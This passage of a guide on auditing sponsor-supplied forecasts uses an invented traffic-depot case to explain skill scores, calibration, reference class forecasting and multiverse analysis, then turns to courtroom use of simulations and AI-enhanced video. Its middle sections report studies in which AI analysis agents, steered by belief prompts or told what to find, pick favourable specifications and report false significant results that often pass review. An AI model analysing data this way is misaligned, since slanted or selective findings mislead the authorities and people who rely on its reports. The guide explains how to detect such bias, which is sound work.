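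Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the July comparison relies on human forecasts from 2024, which the institute extends statistically. Good Judgment has an interest in this objection because it sells human forecasts, but the institute acknowledges the weakness and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. The objection doesn't apply to the Metaculus result, because people and bots answered the same questions in the same season.

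The depot forecast is conditional. It estimates how much delay there will be if the depot opens, compared with what would happen otherwise. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models on conditional questions about a year ago, and the models did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected steady improvement, but thought in November that AI was still behind the best superforecasters on these questions. They are preparing a new test.

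A good record also applies only to the system that earned it. The top systems in these tables are language models that search for news and reason about it, whereas the depot model fits patterns in queue data. The authority therefore has to ask for the depot model's own record.

### Error, calibration and skill

*Error* is the difference between a forecast and what happened. The average size of the errors shows how far off a typical forecast is. If the errors mostly go in one direction, the model has a *bias*. A model whose forecasts are 3 seconds too low at every depot has the same average error size as one whose forecasts are 3 seconds too low at half the depots and 3 seconds too high at the rest, but only the first consistently favours developers.

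Suppose the engineer backtests the depot model on 20 existing depots, keeping each junction's records out of the training data, and finds an average error of 3.0 seconds. That may seem good for a permit limit of 15 seconds, but it needs a baseline. A simple one is to forecast, for each depot, the average added delay at the other 19. Suppose this baseline has an average error of 2.8 seconds. The *skill score* measures how much of the baseline's error the model removes:

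skill = 1 − (model's error ÷ baseline's error) = 1 − (3.0 ÷ 2.8) ≈ −7%

A perfect model has a skill of 100%, and one that only matches the baseline has 0%. The depot model did slightly worse than the simple average. With only 20 depots, a difference of 0.2 seconds could easily be due to chance, so the engineer can't conclude that the model is worse. But the engineer has no evidence that it is better either, and it cost far more.

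Sponsors can raise the skill score by choosing a weak baseline. If the average depot adds 12 seconds, a baseline that always forecasts no added delay is wrong by 12 seconds on average. The same model has a skill of 75% against that baseline.

The backtest also helps with the permit decision. If the errors are normally distributed without bias, an average absolute error of 3.0 seconds means a standard deviation of about 3.8 seconds. That is close to the 4 seconds assumed after the rerun, so the written claim still fails.

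A forecaster is well *calibrated* if the events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Likewise, their 90% uncertainty ranges should contain the measured value about 90% of the time. If the developer's modellers published 90% ranges for ten earlier depots and only six contained the measured delay, the ranges were almost certainly too narrow. With well-calibrated ranges, six or fewer would contain the measured delay in only about one in 80 sets of ten.

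A forecast can be well calibrated without being useful. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, 100 cardinals are about to elect one of themselves pope. A forecaster who gives each of them a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of who will win. Another gives 10% each to five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the others. The second forecaster is less well calibrated but more useful, and has a Brier score about 14% better.

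A Brier score also means little without a baseline. If 5% of depots break their permit limit, someone who gives every depot a 5% chance will average a Brier score of about 0.05 without knowing anything about any particular depot. For events that happen half the time, always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25. A sponsor who advertises a Brier score of 0.05 may only have forecast rare events.

Some ForecastBench questions come with the current prediction-market price, which is a strong baseline that a forecaster could simply copy. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, counted 442 forecasters who by August had done worse than the price they were given. None beat it after allowing for the number of forecasters tested, although the human superforecasters and one AI system came close. Market prices are hard to beat, so these forecasters aren't necessarily poor, but a forecaster with a respectable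 score may still add little to freely available information.

### Rare and unfamiliar conditions

An average can also hide large errors on the evenings that matter most. If a model is off by 1 second on 240 ordinary evenings and by 25 seconds on ten evenings with a football match, its average error is just under 2 seconds. Ten match evenings also give the model little data to learn from.

Weather researchers spent much of 2026 arguing about how well AI models forecast record-breaking weather. In April, in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with the high-resolution physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and found that the physics model forecast such weather better. One likely reason is that developers train many AI weather models to minimise squared error,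 which rewards forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. If a day is equally likely to reach 30 or 40 degrees, the best forecast by that standard is 35, so the model will seldom forecast a record.

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include the lead author of the April paper, reports that the same forecasts lead to different verdicts depending on how they are scored. The physics model tended to win on scores that counted only the occasions when a record fell, but that method ignores false alarms, so it rewards any model that forecasts extremes too often. The AI models generally did better on scores that also counted false alarms. Their errors were mostly missed records, while the physics model's were mostly false alarms.

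Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared two newer AI models that produce many possible outcomes instead of one with the European Centre's *ensemble*, a set of physics forecasts with slightly different starting points. For record heat over land in 2022, forecast three days ahead, the AI models' Brier skill scores against the ensemble were 24% and 21%. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI models. Records happened about as often as the AI models forecast, but 1.48 times as often as the ensemble forecast. A standard statistical correction improved the ensemble but did not close the gap in skill. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), a study of 178 tropical cyclones, found that two AI models in operational use beat the ensemble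 by a wider margin near cyclones than worldwide.

So it is no longer reasonable to assume that an AI model will fail on extremes. But researchers trained these weather models on decades of data from the whole planet and could check them against many records. The depot model has no comparable data or records, so its developer can't rely on the weather models' success.

The weather debate also shows how to test the depot model fairly. The engineer should measure its accuracy separately on busy evenings, and choose those evenings by something known in advance, such as the traffic or a match. If a resident's expert instead chooses the evenings when the delay turned out to be over 15 seconds, even a very good model will look too optimistic, because those are the evenings when delays were worse than expected.

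### What happened to similar projects

A new depot will always differ somewhat from the ones in the data. The authority can address this by looking at how earlier forecasts for similar projects turned out. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky came up with this idea, and the Danish researcher Bent Flyvbjerg developed it into a procedure called *reference class forecasting*. The planner picks a group of similar finished projects, works out how far off their forecasts were, and adjusts the new forecast accordingly.

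Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl (2005), in *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?*, compared forecast and actual use for 210 transport projects in 14 countries. The 27 rail projects attracted, on average, about half the passengers forecast, and nine in ten rail forecasts were too high. The 183 road projects carried, on average, about 9.5% more traffic than forecast, but some forecasts were too high and others too low, and half were off by more than 20%. The forecasts hadn't become more accurate over 30 years.

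*The Changing Accuracy of Traffic Forecasts* (Hoque, Erhardt and colleagues, 2022) gives a better picture of road forecasts than earlier work because it uses a larger sample of 1,291 projects in the United States and Europe. Traffic was 6% below forecast on average, and the typical forecast was off by 17%. Newer forecasts were more accurate than older ones. Traffic exceeded forecasts on roads that opened between the 1980s and the early 2000s, but fell short on later ones. Unemployment after the 2008 recession explains much of that shortfall. A planner who used the results from 1990s roads to correct a forecast in 2007 would have raised it when it should have been lowered.

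The sponsor's interest also matters when choosing the comparison group. Bain (2009), in *Error and Optimism Bias in Toll Road Traffic Forecasts*, found that traffic on more than 100 toll roads averaged 23% below forecast. Bidders for toll roads have a reason to forecast heavy use, whereas a depot developer has a reason to forecast light traffic. The authority should therefore look for other depots whose developers needed a permit, ideally with forecasts by the same firm.

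Suppose the firm behind the depot forecast worked on ten earlier depots that are now open, and someone timed the queues before and after each opening. The added delay was typically 1.4 times the published forecast, and at least 1.8 times in two of the ten. At those ratios, the 9 seconds published for the new depot would typically become 12.6 seconds, and at least 16.2 seconds if the forecast is as far off as the worst two.

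The typical outcome is within the limit, but the written claim requires at least a 90% chance of staying within it. The depot will exceed 15 seconds if the ratio is above 1.67, as it was in at least two of the ten earlier projects. Ten projects are a small sample, and even if the true chance of a ratio that high were only 10%, two or more out of ten would have one about a quarter of the time. The record neither disproves nor supports the developer's claim.

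The authority should compile the list of ten from planning registers, because the firm would be tempted to leave out its worst forecasts. The list will still contain only projects that got permits, and projects whose forecasts happen to be too low get them more easily, which tends to raise the ratio. The comparison is still fair, because the new depot's permit also depends on its forecast.

This correction applies to published figures and not to the rerun average of 12 seconds. An opponent of the depot may want to multiply 12 by 1.4 to get 16.8 seconds, which is over the limit, but this may count the same problem twice. If the firm habitually publishes a favourable run, that partly explains why real delays were 1.4 times its forecasts. Suppose it always published a figure a quarter below the average of its runs, as 9 is a quarter below 12. Then the real delays were only 1.05 times the average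 run, and 12 × 1.05 gives 12.6 seconds, the same as 9 × 1.4. To correct the 12 directly, the engineer would have to rerun the firm's old models and compare their averages with the measured delays. The same caution applies if the authority has already replaced 40 lorries an hour with a higher number, because the firm may have underestimated lorries in its earlier projects too.

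## Testing other reasonable model choices

The rerun average of 12 seconds still depends on choices that the developer's modeller made, such as which depots to take lorry numbers from. Another competent modeller could have chosen differently and got 11 seconds, or 20. To find out how much these choices affect the result, the engineer has to change the specification, because rerunning the model with new seeds repeats the same one.

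### Changing one choice, then several

*Sensitivity analysis* measures how much a model's result changes when someone changes its inputs or assumptions. The simplest version changes one thing at a time. For the invented depot, the engineer might raise the lorries from 40 to 60 an hour, note the new forecast, then return to 40 before trying faster traffic growth.

Changing one assumption at a time can miss a problem that appears only when two change together. Suppose an approach lane can pass 900 vehicles an hour and will carry 840 without the depot, or 880 with the depot's 40 lorries. Raising the number of lorries to 60 brings the total to 900, which the lane can just manage. Keeping 40 lorries and adding 20 cars for faster growth also brings it to 900. With both changes, 920 vehicles arrive, 20 of them are still queuing at the end of the hour, and the last driver waits about 80 seconds.

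*What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) uses a borrowed comparison to argue that varying one choice at a time can't test a model, just as shaking one ladder can't test a scaffold made of several joined together. Changing one choice at a time also leaves most combinations untried. Ten choices with two options each make 1,024 specifications, and this method runs only 11 of them, including the baseline.

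Saltelli and colleagues recommend changing all the uncertain assumptions together, including the scenario, then working out which ones cause most of the spread in the results. A developer who tests the lorry numbers only under slow traffic growth hasn't shown what happens when growth is fast.

Even a joint test covers only the range that someone chose for each input. Saltelli and colleagues give the example of the safety model for a planned nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, which linked 286 smaller models. The modellers assumed that between 0.02 and 1 millimetre of water a year would seep through the rock. Later evidence from inside the mountain suggested about 3 metres a year. The modellers had apparently gone wrong by treating cracked rock as uniform, and no test within their original range would have revealed the error. A developer who varies the number of lorries only between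 36 and 44 an hour runs the same risk, because the result will look stable even if the true number is far outside that range.

### Auditing the assumptions

Saltelli and colleagues therefore proposed *sensitivity auditing*, which extends the check to how people built the model and what they used it for. It has seven rules, which the table applies to the depot.

| Rule, in short | What the authority might ask |
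|---|---|
| Look out for models used as rhetoric | Can a resident follow how the lorry numbers become a delay? |
| Hunt for assumptions | What has to be true for the forecast to be right, including things nobody wrote down? |
| Detect garbage in, garbage out | Did the developer narrow the range of lorry numbers to make the forecast look precise? |
| Find the sensitive assumptions before critics do | Which assumption would an opponent attack first, and did the developer test it? |
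| Aim for transparency | Can an outsider rerun the model? |
| Do the right sums | Is delay at the junction the right measure if drivers will move to the side streets? |
| Focus the analysis | Do the tests bear on the 15-second limit, and do they change everything together? |

"Garbage in, garbage out", which usually refers to bad data, here means hiding the uncertainty in the inputs because the output would otherwise be too vague to use. Opponents can instead exaggerate uncertainty. *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) warns that people do this to prevent action, for example by claiming that a policy's effect is unclear.

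Assumption hunting exposed weak points in a Dutch estimate of how many childhood leukaemia cases overhead power lines might cause. In 2000 the Health Council of the Netherlands reported a fairly consistent association between the disease and living near the lines. The government asked a public health institute how many cases the lines would cause if the link was causal, and the institute estimated 0.4 to 0.5 a year, out of about 110 nationwide. Researchers later listed 35 assumptions behind that figure, and a workshop that included the institute's own experts ranked them by likely influence. The most influential assumptions also had the weakest support. The most troublesome ones were built into numbers the institute had taken from other fields, so nobody would have found them by studying its calculations.

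The depot model may have a similar weakness. The modeller treats 40 lorries an hour as an input, but that number depends on earlier decisions about which depots count as comparable.

### Writing the list before seeing the results

A *multiverse analysis* runs all reasonable specifications and reports the spread of results. Whoever writes the list of specifications greatly influences that spread, so the parties should agree on the list before anyone runs the analysis.

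The engineer can make a first draft by following the modeller's steps from the raw counts to the final figure, noting at each step what another competent modeller might have done. The written claim has already settled some choices, such as the hour from 5 to 6 pm and the occupied housing estate. Four are still open:

- **Trip rate.** The developer's six depots give 40 lorries an hour. Adding the two that it left out gives 54, and scaling the six by floor area gives 60.
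- **Scenario.** Other traffic might grow by 1% or 2% a year until the depot opens.
- **Time window.** The developer counted vehicles in one term-time week, and the engineer has counted them in another.
- **Baseline.** The site used to be a builder's yard. The developer compares the depot with the yard back in use, which subtracts the yard's lorries from the added traffic. The residents compare it with the empty site that is there now.

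That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 specifications. The engineer leaves out counts from the school holidays because nobody could defend using them for a claim about term time.

Deciding what is reasonable takes judgment, and the sponsor shouldn't do it alone. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) used four AI agents to test the conclusions of ten published studies. The first listed the possible choices. Before any estimates were made, the second rated each choice valid, questionable or invalid, based on whether it had a theoretical justification, was statistically valid and added something new. The third ran the specifications, and the fourth checked the code. The median cost was $56 a paper.

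The second agent's ratings were open to dispute. When another company's model repeated the whole process, the two analyses agreed on only 66% of the options that both had listed, and four of the ten overall verdicts differed. For one paper, the other model never proposed a correction for an existing trend, and 46% of its specifications supported the published conclusion, compared with 10% in the first analysis. Gao and Xiao recommend combining lists from several models.

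People should also add to the list, because agents can all overlook the same options. In a pilot study, 150 agents analysed stock market data, and none used an approach that 58% of human teams had chosen in an earlier study, although the wording of the agents' instructions may partly explain this.

In the depot case, the developer and the residents could each propose options and give reasons. An engineer whom both accept would rule on the proposals, and the authority would publish the list before the runs. The developer has an advantage because it already knows how some specifications turn out. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) addresses a similar problem in research, where someone can try a released language model many times before registering an analysis plan. It proposes registering the plan for the next model, which nobody outside the company building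 it can run yet. The depot authority could similarly include a counting week that hasn't happened yet.

*Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that many poorly justified alternatives can hide a real effect, and that no multiverse is the "correct" one. It also notes that a multiverse made with AI gives a dishonest analyst more results to choose from. If the developer offers its own multiverse, the authority should ask when the developer listed the alternatives.

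### Twenty-four depot forecasts

The engineer runs all 24 specifications, using the same twenty seeds for each so that chance affects them in much the same way. The table gives the average added delay in seconds.

| Baseline | Growth | Week counted | 40 lorries an hour | 54 lorries an hour | 60 lorries an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yard in use | 1% | Developer's | **12.0** (the developer's choice) | 16.8 | 18.6 |
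| Yard in use | 1% | Engineer's | 11.0 | 15.4 | 17.1 |
| Yard in use | 2% | Developer's | 13.2 | 18.5 | 20.5 |
| Yard in use | 2% | Engineer's | 12.1 | 16.9 | 18.8 |
| Empty site | 1% | Developer's | 13.4 | 18.8 | 20.8 |
| Empty site | 1% | Engineer's | 12.3 | 17.2 | 19.1 |
| Empty site | 2% | Developer's | 14.8 | 20.7 | 22.9 |
| Empty site | 2% | Engineer's | 13.6 | 19.0 | 21.0 |

The developer's figure of 12 seconds is the second lowest of the 24, and 16 exceed the 15-second limit. The developer didn't make every choice in its own favour, since using the engineer's week gives lower figures throughout.

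All eight forecasts with 40 lorries are within the limit, and all sixteen with 54 or 60 are over it. Gao and Xiao measure a choice's importance by how much the share of specifications supporting the conclusion changes from one option to another. For the trip rate, that share goes from 100% to 0%. For each of the other three choices, it stays at a third whichever option the engineer picks. The parties can therefore stop arguing about counting weeks and find out whether the two depots that the developer left out are atypical.

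Two thirds of the 24 specifications put the depot over the limit, but that isn't the probability that it will break the limit, because the specifications aren't random draws from possible futures. The share is two thirds because the list contains one trip rate that passes and two that fail. Adding a rate to the list would change the share without changing anything about the depot. If the developer persuaded the authority to add a rate of 38 lorries an hour, all eight new forecasts would pass and the share over the limit would fall to half. If the residents got a rate of 65 added, it would rise to three quarters.

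To get a probability, someone has to judge how likely each option is. If the engineer thinks there is a 70% chance that 40 is the best of the three trip rates, the sixteen failing forecasts should get a combined probability of 30%, not 67%. That still ignores the model's own errors. By the earlier estimate, those errors leave a 23% chance that the true value behind the 12-second forecast is over the limit, even if all the inputs are right. All 24 forecasts also come from the same model, so a fault in it could make them all wrong in the same direction.

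A conclusion can hold up across many specifications and still be wrong. In one of Gao and Xiao's ten papers, 91 specifications (47%) gave a statistically significant result in the published direction, but 90 of them also showed an "effect" before the event that was supposed to have caused it.

Sponsors often assure readers that their results hold under other assumptions. Five of the ten papers contained an explicit assurance of this kind that their own data didn't support. A counterparty should therefore ask for the table behind any such assurance.

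### Agents with opposite beliefs

The developer may have given the whole analysis to an AI agent, which then made these choices. Views that the developer shares with the agent can influence those choices.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) tested this in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, published in July. They chose four disputed questions: whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, whether coffee affects health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether a ratio of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question, they gave the same data to two groups of 20 agents running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, for a total of 160 reports. The groups differed only in a short paragraph that described the agent as a scientist with a particular belief. On the first question, for example, one group was described as wanting much tougher immigration laws and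 the other as wanting much looser ones. Both groups were told to analyse the data rigorously, and neither was asked for a particular result.

Each agent worked in ten rounds, fitting ten statistical models in each and using the results to decide what to try next. At the end, it picked one of its 100 models as its main finding.

The two groups of agents reported different results on all four questions. On the immigration question, they can be compared with people, because 42 human research teams with known views had already analysed the same data. For each extra percentage point of immigrants, the anti-immigration teams' average estimate of the effect on support for welfare was 2.8 percentage points lower than the pro-immigration teams' estimate. The gap between the two groups of agents was 2.0 points, or 72% of the human gap, but its statistical strength was nearly nine times as great.

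Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real link from the data. The two groups still differed by 0.8 points, which can only have come from the choices they made.

According to the logs, the two groups got nearly identical results in the first round, then drifted apart as each agent reacted to its own results. When a simple model showed that immigration slightly reduced support for welfare, an anti-immigration agent treated this as a finding, whereas a pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for them. Both including and omitting this adjustment are standard practice. The agents widened the gap further when they chose which of their 100 models to report.

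Most of these reports passed review when read individually. Miao and colleagues had an agent from a different company, OpenAI, check them for errors serious enough to make a result untrustworthy. It passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%), at about the same rate for both beliefs, and all the gaps above come from those 137. People with doctoral-level training in statistics then judged 40 of the reports, three to each report, and a majority passed 31 (78%). A planning committee that reads one report carefully could therefore miss the problem.

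Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so a developer could order 100 reports for $168 and submit the most favourable one. A prompt that begins "local opponents always exaggerate traffic" may be enough to influence the model choices, even if the developer never asks for a low delay figure.

### Where a reported result falls among the alternatives

If a counterparty can run the alternatives, it can see how unusual the sponsor's result is among them. Miao and colleagues measure this with the *m-value*, short for multiverse value:

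m = 2 × the smaller of Pr[T(D, A) ≤ t₀] and Pr[T(D, A) ≥ t₀]

Here t₀ is the reported result, D is the data, A is an analysis drawn at random from a declared set of acceptable ones, and T(D, A) is the result of applying that analysis to the data. The m-value is twice the smaller of two shares, the share of acceptable analyses with results at or above t₀ and the share with results at or below it. The smaller share is doubled because an extreme result could lie on either side. The better-known *p-value* is the chance of getting a result at least as extreme by applying the same analysis to new data if there were no real effect, whereas the m-value is calculated by varying the analysis on the same data.

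Nobody can list every acceptable analysis of a large survey, so Miao and colleagues sample them with agents, a method they call *Agentic Bootstrap*. For the immigration question, they ran 20 agents with each of the two beliefs and 20 with none, and kept every model the agents tried, not only the ones they reported. This produced about 6,000 models, of which 4,392 passed the review. They then calculate the m-value by counting how many of these results are at least as extreme as the reported one. The set cost about $100 and can be used to test any claim about the same question and data.

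If researchers reported typical analyses from this set, 5% of their results would have an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% of the 897 results from the 42 human teams did. The excess was larger among statistically significant results, where 40% of the teams' results had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents'. Miao and colleagues regard this as consistent with substantial selective reporting. Another possible reason is that about a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that no agent had tried, and some of those may have given extreme results for good reasons.

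An m-value therefore has meaning only in relation to the declared set. The agents, their instructions and the reviewer's standards all affect which analyses are included. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt the set with a different company's agent, 93% of the decisions about which human results fell below 0.05 were the same. This suggests the choice of agent matters little for that question, but a set that leaves out an important method will still give misleading m-values.

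Two of the 24 forecasts for the depot are 12 seconds or lower, including the developer's own. That is 8.3%, so the two-sided m-value is about 0.17, too high to flag the developer's forecast at the usual 0.05 level. No forecast could have been flagged at that level, because even the lowest of 24 has a two-sided m-value of 0.083. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 40 specifications. The authority could decide beforehand to count only the low side, since that is where the developer's interest lies, but the developer's forecast would still have an m-value of 0.083.

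So the m-value gives no reason for suspicion, even though the conclusion fails in two thirds of the specifications. The m-value shows whether the developer's forecast is unusual, but the authority also has to know whether the depot will stay within the limit. Conversely, if a developer reported the lowest of a thousand forecasts, the m-value would be 0.002, but the developer would still deserve the permit if all thousand were safely under 15 seconds.

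### Telling an agent what to find

Some sponsors also tell the agent which result they want. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) measured the effect in 4,946 runs with four language models. The agents tested three hypotheses: that football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players, that AI tools slow programmers down, and that people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their ideology more closely. Each agent received one of five instructions, which ranged from calling the hypothesis implausible to openly encouraging a search for an analysis that supports it.

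Between those two extremes, the share of agents concluding that the data supported the hypothesis rose by 34 percentage points for television news and by 66 for programming. Calling a hypothesis plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference.

An AI auditor read the full record of each run, including abandoned attempts, and rejected a third of the runs. It rejected more than half of those given either of the two instructions to seek confirmation, compared with 21% to 23% of the others. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the differences but didn't remove them. Miao and colleagues' reviewers, by contrast, had only a summary of the final analysis. A counterparty that wants to catch this kind of search therefore needs the logs. Bertran and colleagues want analysts to publish their exact prompts, as they do data and code, along with the results of a multiverse analysis.

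Separately from the reproduction tests described earlier, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave the immigration question to newer versions of Claude Code and Codex in June. With neutral instructions, Claude Code concluded that immigration reduces support for social policy in 2 of 20 runs. When instructed to select the results that best fitted that hypothesis, it reached that conclusion in 18 of 20. The estimates hardly changed. The share that were significantly negative rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Codex mostly did not follow the instruction, and the number of its runs reaching that conclusion rose from 3 to 5.

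Claude Code's reports changed in how they got from the numbers to the conclusion. In 11 of the 20 neutral runs, the plan included a rule such as "support if at least four of the six estimates are negative and significant". Only 8 of the 20 runs with the biased instruction had one, and at least 10 of the other 12 declared support. A reader would have found little wrong in the tables but would have been misled by the conclusion alone. The depot authority has some protection because its written claim is a rule of this kind.

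Alizadeh and colleagues also tried stating a belief without asking for a result, and found almost no effect. This seems to contradict Miao and colleagues, most likely because the experiments measured different things. Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with none and averaged all the estimates in a run. Miao and colleagues compared two opposite beliefs, reminded each agent of its perspective in every round, and looked at the single result it picked from 100. A sponsor that submits one figure after many rounds of work is closer to what Miao and colleagues studied.

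The newest agents still produce false findings. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four of the leading agents data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a statistically significant result 54% to 98% of the time. A properly conducted test would produce one about 5% of the time.

They also propose a correction that works because an agent, unlike a person, can start again without remembering its first attempt. The tester runs the code for the agent's chosen analysis on many random subsets of the data and notes which subsets give a result at least as impressive as the original. The tester then gives subsets to a fresh copy of the agent and records when it chooses the same analysis again. If it does so 2.4 times as often on the impressive subsets as overall, its choice depended on the result, and the tester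 multiplies the p-value by 2.4. A p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.07, which is no longer significant. In simulations, the correction reduced the rate of false findings to nearly 5%.

The method assumes that nobody rewrote the prompt after seeing results. If the depot modeller read the agent's first answer and asked it to "reconsider the busy depots", rerunning the agent can't show what the modeller would have typed given other data. The developer's forecast also has no p-value to correct. But the authority can adapt the method by giving the developer's agent the original prompt with altered delay figures and checking whether it still leaves out the two busy depots. If it leaves them out only when they would push the forecast over the limit, the authority has good reason to put them back.

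### Simulated survey respondents

A developer could also ask a language model to play local residents, then report that 62% of 1,000 simulated neighbours support the depot. Researchers call such groups *silicon samples*. The developer has to choose a model, its settings, the wording of the questions and how much to tell the model about each person, and any of these choices can change the answers.

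Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, tried 252 ways of simulating the answers that 85 people had given to two psychological questionnaires. The real scores on the two questionnaires had a correlation of 0.26. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relationship and −1 is a perfect opposite.) The simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. The most accurate version gave 0.24, but raising only its temperature setting, from 1 to 1.5, gave −0.18.

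Cummins then repeated a well-known published test of silicon samples in 66 ways, using 500 people from a US election survey. He also recalculated the match for the original paper's simulated answers, whose patterns had a correlation of 0.72 with the human ones. In the 53 versions that gave usable results, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. A sponsor could pick a version near the top of that range and describe the method as validated.

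Choosing the version that best matches some real answers doesn't reliably solve the problem. Cummins did this with half of the 85 people and found a version that gave 0.169, when the true figure for that half was 0.165. For the other half, the same version gave −0.02, when the true figure was 0.357. The approach worked much better with the 500 people. Versions that did well on one measure often did badly on another, so a simulation that gets the average opinion right may still be wrong about which residents object.

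Cummins advises researchers to decide in advance what the simulated answers are for, which real survey they will compare them with, what counts as a good match and which versions of the simulation they will try. If the developer can't produce such a plan, it has given the authority no reason to trust the 62%. The developer could test its simulation against a survey of a few hundred real households near the junction, though the authority might then prefer to use the survey alone.

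## Checking images, maps and animations

Few residents will study a table of 24 forecasts, but everyone at the public meeting watched the depot animation. The engineer has to check the animation separately from the forecasts, and the right checks depend on how it was made.

### Animations, simulations and filled-in images

An animation illustrates what someone already believes. If a crash expert thinks two cars were 50 metres from a junction, the animator draws them there. A simulation calculates where the cars go, and the expert relies on the result. Simulation software can turn its results into a video that looks similar to an animation, so Expert Institute's *Computer Simulations in the Courtroom* advises lawyers to assess the calculation and the video separately. A generative AI model can also add detail that nobody measured or calculated.

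| Kind of picture | What decides where the lorries are | What the developer should show |
|---|---|---|
| Animation | An animator following an expert's opinion | That the scene matches the opinion, and that the opinion has other support |
| Simulation video | The traffic model's calculation | The run behind the video, and evidence that the model is accurate for this use |
| AI-filled image | A generative model's guess at what looks plausible | The original picture, and everything the AI added or changed |

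The invented depot video could combine all three, with queues from the traffic model, a camera path chosen by an animator and a road surface drawn by an image generator. The engineer should ask for the file of vehicle positions from the model run. If the developer has one, the engineer can pick a moment in the video, count the queuing vehicles and compare the count with the file, but otherwise the video is only an illustration.

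A rougher check needs only published figures. The average number of vehicles held up at any moment equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average delay. If 2,400 vehicles an hour arrive and each is delayed by an average of 40 seconds, about 27 are held up at a typical moment. If a video shows six, it depicts an unusually quiet moment or didn't come from the forecast.

*Rule 107. Illustrative Aids* (2024) of the Federal Rules of Evidence has governed illustrations in US federal courts since December 2024. A judge may allow one unless the danger of prejudice, confusion or delay substantially outweighs its usefulness. The illustration isn't evidence, and jurors can't take it into their deliberations unless all parties consent or the judge finds good cause. It must go into the court record where practicable, which helps an appeal court review it.

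The rule doesn't require a party to show the illustration to its opponent first. According to committee reports from the Judicial Conference (2023), the federal courts' policy body, the drafters proposed a notice requirement but dropped it after lawyers complained of the burden. An opponent may therefore see an animation for the first time when the jury does, and should try to agree on a date for exchanging illustrations.

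*How New Rule On Illustrative Aids Is Faring In Federal Courts* (Glover, Patel and Yu, 2025) describes a New York trade-secrets case about two computer programs. The court held that videos made from screenshots could be evidence if the party authenticated the screenshots, and illustrations if it didn't. A planning authority could do something similar by keeping the depot video out of the committee's papers until the developer produces the model run it was made from.

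### Crash simulations in two courts

A court may admit a simulation or video and leave its details for the opponent to check. In *Jensen v. Crete Carrier* (U.S. District Court for the District of Utah, 2025), a cyclist's expert had simulated an accident involving a truck. The trucking company wanted the simulations excluded, arguing that the expert had assumed the wrong truck weights. The judge questioned him without the jury present, found his method reliable and allowed the simulations. She also allowed seven videos of the company's trucks turning into its terminal, but only as illustrations. The company could raise the disputed weights, and the different makes and loads of the filmed trucks, in cross-examination.

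In Vermont Superior Court's *Ardesh v. O'Reilly Auto Enterprises, LLC* (2026), the defence expert ran a program called Virtual Crash on the data that the injured driver's expert had used. The driver objected that the defence expert didn't understand how the program did its calculations. The court allowed his testimony because Vermont requires an investigator to know how to use software, but not how its programming works. It also noted that federal courts in Alabama, Oklahoma and Wyoming had let experts rely on the program.

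Both courts treated the objections as reasons to give the evidence less weight, not to exclude it, so neither ruling shows that a simulation was accurate. Leaving the inputs to cross-examination is reasonable when the other side's expert can enter a different truck weight and see what changes, but less so when the sponsor keeps the model to itself. Neither ruling dealt with a machine-learned model, and the depot developer can't point to years of use by independent experts.

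Sponsors often answer that their software "has been validated", but that answer is incomplete unless they say for what use. The Expert Institute article describes an expert who used Madymo, a program that simulates human bodies in crashes, to estimate the risk of a fracture in the upper spine. Madymo's makers had validated the body models for many uses, but not that one. Similarly, a depot model may forecast average delay well but never have been tested on where individual lorries stop, which is what the video shows.

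The opponent also needs someone who knows the software. In another case from the article, an expert handed over three of the 35 files a simulation had produced and said he had deleted the rest. The lawyers wouldn't have known that files were missing without an expert of their own.

### Detail that no camera recorded

In *Washington v. Puloka* (2024), an AI tool added detail to a real recording. The state charged Joshua Puloka with three murders after a shooting. A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of it on an iPhone, and Puloka's lawyers offered a version of the blurred video sharpened with Topaz Video AI.

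The AI-enhanced video had about 16 times as many pixels as the original, so the tool had added roughly 15 in every 16. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*, the state's forensic video analyst testified that the tool had also removed marks from individual frames and altered shapes and colours.

The main problem was how the generative tool produced new pixels, since conventional resizing adds pixels too. Resizing calculates each new pixel from its neighbours with a published formula, so another analyst can repeat the process exactly. A generative tool predicts new pixels from patterns in its training images. If a number plate is a grey smear, resizing gives a larger smear, but a generative tool may draw crisp characters that the camera never recorded.

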